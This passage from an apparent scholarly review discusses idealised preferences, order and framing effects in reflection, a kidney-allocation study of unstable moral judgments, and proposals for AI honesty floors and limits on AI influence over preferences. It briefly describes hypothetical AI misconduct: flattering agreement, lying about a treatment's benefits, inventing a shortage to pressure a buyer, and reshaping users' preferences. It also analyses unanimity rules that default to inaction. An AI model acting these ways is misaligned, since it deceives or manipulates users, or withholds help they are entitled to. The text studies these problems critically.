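Some philosophers doubt that even unlimited information would produce a single answer. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how an informed version of a person could learn what each of their possible lives would be like. Descriptions are not enough, because people can understand some experiences only by having them. But if the informed self lives through the lives in turn, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. For example, someone who has already lived several other lives cannot find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know little of other ways of life.

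Sobel considers wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This prevents earlier lives from affecting how the person experiences later ones, but the person must then absorb many lifetimes at once, and we have little reason to trust the preferences of someone in that condition. Sobel also worries that the informed self might see the actual person's limited life much as we might see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that death would be better. The same problem applies to Railton's informed adviser, which may find the life it is advising on intolerable.

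Connie Rosati raises a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How well people can appreciate a way of life depends partly on their character, and no single character is suited to appreciating every life. For example, a person may need faith to fully understand a nun's life and need to lack it to fully understand a sceptic's. An informed self who kept one character would therefore misjudge some lives, while one who changed character for each life would still have to compare them from some point of view. Rosati also asks why the actual person should accept the informed self's verdict, since the informed self may have changed so much that its approval means little to them.

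The outcome of more modest kinds of reflection can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the graduate choosing between nursing and law rates her leaning towards nursing at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Talking to a nurse moves her halfway from her current position towards 1, and talking to a lawyer moves her halfway towards 0.

| Order of conversations | After the first | After the second | She then leans towards |
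|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, then lawyer | 0.75 | 0.375 | Law |
| Lawyer, then nurse | 0.25 | 0.625 | Nursing |

If she kept talking to the two of them in turn, her view wouldn't settle. It would end up swinging between about one third and two thirds, always favouring whoever spoke last. But if each new conversation counted for less than the one before, moving her a half, then a third, then a quarter of the way towards the speaker's view, she would be at 0.5 after two conversations in either order. So whether her reflection reaches a stable result depends on how she weighs new considerations against old ones, and more time to think may not be enough.

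Framing, like order, affects the preferences people express. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than the equivalent death rates. People's preferences can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A conversation meant to reveal someone's preferences has to use some wording and some kind of question, so it may influence the answer.

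That gives some power to whoever guides the reflection. A careers adviser employed by a nursing school could arrange for the graduate to meet the nurse last without telling her anything false. In Blair and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's output determined which alternatives people considered. Yudkowsky suggests that programmers extrapolating the preferences of humanity as a whole should follow the advice they would give to rivals whose values they reject. The programmers would not want those rivals to trust their own present opinions, so the programmers shouldn't trust theirs either. This is a good argument against building one group's conclusions into the machine, but two groups could both accept it and still choose different ways to extrapolate.

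### Acting only where the idealisations agree

One reply to Sobel and Rosati is that most decisions need far less than full information. The person who wants cherry pie needs to know about one allergy, and can learn about it without experiencing many different lives. This reply works well for small factual mistakes, but it is less useful to the graduate, because she also wants to know what kind of person each career would make her.

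Another reply is that there are several reasonable idealisations, and an assistant should act only where they agree. Bernheim and Rangel treat a person's actual choices in a similar way, leaving two options unranked when the choices conflict. Suppose the graduate would prefer nursing after some kinds of reflection and law after others, but would never want to pay for a fraudulent training course. An assistant could then warn her about the fraud and leave the choice of career to her, without having to decide which kind of reflection revealed her real preference.

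The disadvantage is that complete agreement is rare. If 20 idealisations each had a 90% chance of approving an action, and their verdicts were independent, all 20 would approve it only 12% of the time. In practice their verdicts would be positively correlated, so they would agree more often than this, but adding another idealisation can never enlarge the set of actions they all approve.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines a rule of this kind for people whose preferences change. The rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it in practice. Yudkowsky's version is less strict because a strong majority can outweigh a weak minority, but someone has to decide how much agreement is enough.

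Inaction can also be harmful. If one idealised version of the smoker values the evening cigarette and all the others want her to stop, a machine that acts only when all the versions agree will never help her. Its designers could prevent this by excluding the dissenting version on the grounds that it is still under the influence of addiction, but that would rest on a normative assumption about which kinds of reflection count.

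### Who should get the kidney?

People don't always give the same answer twice, even to serious moral questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to imagine two patients who need a kidney when only one kidney is available. Each patient had a profile of eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks.

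Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient was on the left to make these pairs harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the facts favoured one patient and only one the other, and less consistent when the facts were evenly balanced. Those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each person seemed to find the pair. Extra time evidently didn't settle the hard cases, though slow answers may reflect difficulty that the researchers' measure missed.

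Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The more time there was between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided participants at the median on both measures:

| | Similar model in each session | Changing model |
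|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Inconsistent answers | 55 people | 153 people |

This instability made people much harder to predict. Neural networks that were each trained on one person's choices had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the bottom right of the table than for those in the top left. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on choices from all the participants. For the least stable group, predictions also got worse as time passed after training, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

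Part of this instability is probably noise. Each session's model is based on only 60 answers, so two models could differ even if the person's values had stayed the same. But noise alone wouldn't explain why predictions got worse with time, so some participants probably did change how they decided.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

A learner could begin by measuring how often people contradict themselves within a session. Suppose that each answer has a 10% chance of departing from the person's current view. Two answers in the same session will then disagree 18% of the time, because either one could be the slip (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If the view never changes, answers from different sessions will also disagree 18% of the time. If it changes between sessions with probability c, they will disagree with probability

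0.18 + 0.64c.

Disagreement of 34% would therefore mean that c is 0.25, so the person's view had changed in about a quarter of cases. The kidney study is well suited to this comparison because the same pairs appear both within and across sessions. But the calculation assumes that people are equally careless in every session. Someone who was tired in one session would seem to change their mind and then change it back, so the learner should also check whether the new answer lasts.

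A lasting change in someone's answers may not come from reflection. The participants with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the study went on. A participant who looks only at waiting time by the fifth session may have concluded that waiting time is what matters, or may have found a quick way to get through 60 questions. Keswani and colleagues point out that the learner should give the later answers more weight if the participant has worked out what they value, but rely more on the earlier ones if the participant is tired. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

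The reasons people give for changing their answers allow further tests. If someone says they no longer think past crimes should count, their answers should change for all the pairs where crimes made the difference and stay the same for the others. The learner could also show them an old answer beside a new one and ask which they stand by. If they can explain the change, apply it to new cases and still endorse it a week later, it probably wasn't just a slip. They may still have been persuaded by a bad argument, and whether that disqualifies the new view depends on what we think good reflection involves.

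### Aspirations or influence

Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from the unreliability of expressed preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to align AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but when they rate chatbots they tend to reward agreement. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose fixed minimum requirements for every system. Each system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond these requirements, it can adapt to different cultures and values.

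Their main argument is that developers can check these standards without asking what people prefer, for example by comparing forecasts with events or a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a fixed limit because a system optimised only for outcomes would learn to lie when lying improved them. It might exaggerate a treatment's benefits if that made patients more likely to take it and so improved their health. The same limit would stop a shopping assistant from inventing a shortage to hurry a customer into buying the right television.

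Some of the evidence cited for the gap between aspirations and flaws is weak. In one survey, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But people can believe this and hate it, so the figure doesn't show that they prefer bribery.

Kazeev and Phan's appeal to aspirations is also in tension with their floor. They observe that knowing more and thinking faster already require accuracy and competence, so Yudkowsky's proposal includes half of the floor. It might not include the other half, which forbids lying, because an idealised humanity could decide that some lies told out of kindness are acceptable. Kazeev and Phan would still forbid those lies. They reasonably defend the floor as useful for almost any goal, but it can overrule what people would want on reflection. The floor also leaves most personal decisions open. An honest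 and competent assistant would tell the graduate the truth about both careers, and she would still have to choose one.

Kanwal and Tran doubt that there is always a finished preference to uncover. They argue that people form preferences partly by interacting with others and with technology, so an AI system helps to create the preferences it is trying to learn. They describe the process as

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m),

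where x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b their beliefs. The AI's action is a, and m is the way it presents information and asks questions. The next state of all three, marked with a prime, depends on both a and m. Alignment then includes controlling how the system changes θ.

Kanwal and Tran suggest several limits on this influence. One is that people should endorse what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. By itself, this would reward a system for changing people until they approved, so another limit restricts how far the system may move their preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose someone's appetite for long articles would have stayed at 6 out of 10 for three weeks, but a video app lowers it to 5, then 4, then 3. Summed over the three weeks, the app's influence is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which would break a limit of 5. If rival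 apps would have had the same effect anyway, its influence is zero. The result depends on the chosen comparison, which Kanwal and Tran agree varies with the context. They would not treat leaving a smoker alone as a neutral starting point, because her existing habits may be part of the harm.

The framework is a sketch and has not been tested on people. Within the limits it sets, the system still tries to maximise the person's true well-being, which it cannot observe and has to estimate from behaviour, feedback and language. Treating preferences as constructed therefore leaves the original inference problem in place and adds the question of what influence on them is acceptable.

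The evidence suggests that preferences differ in how much a conversation can change them. A third of the participants in the study of respect revised their comments, but only one of the nine who judged car accidents did. In the kidney study, people were fairly steady when one patient had a clear advantage and wavered when the facts were balanced. Kazeev and Phan's approach is most useful when accurate information is enough to settle what someone wants, as with the allergy and the pie. Kanwal and Tran's concerns matter more for the graduate, whose career might depend on whom she spoke to last. An assistant can't avoid this by keeping its questions neutral, because it still has to ask them in some order. But it could go through the arguments with her in one order today and the other next week, and tell her if her answers differ.
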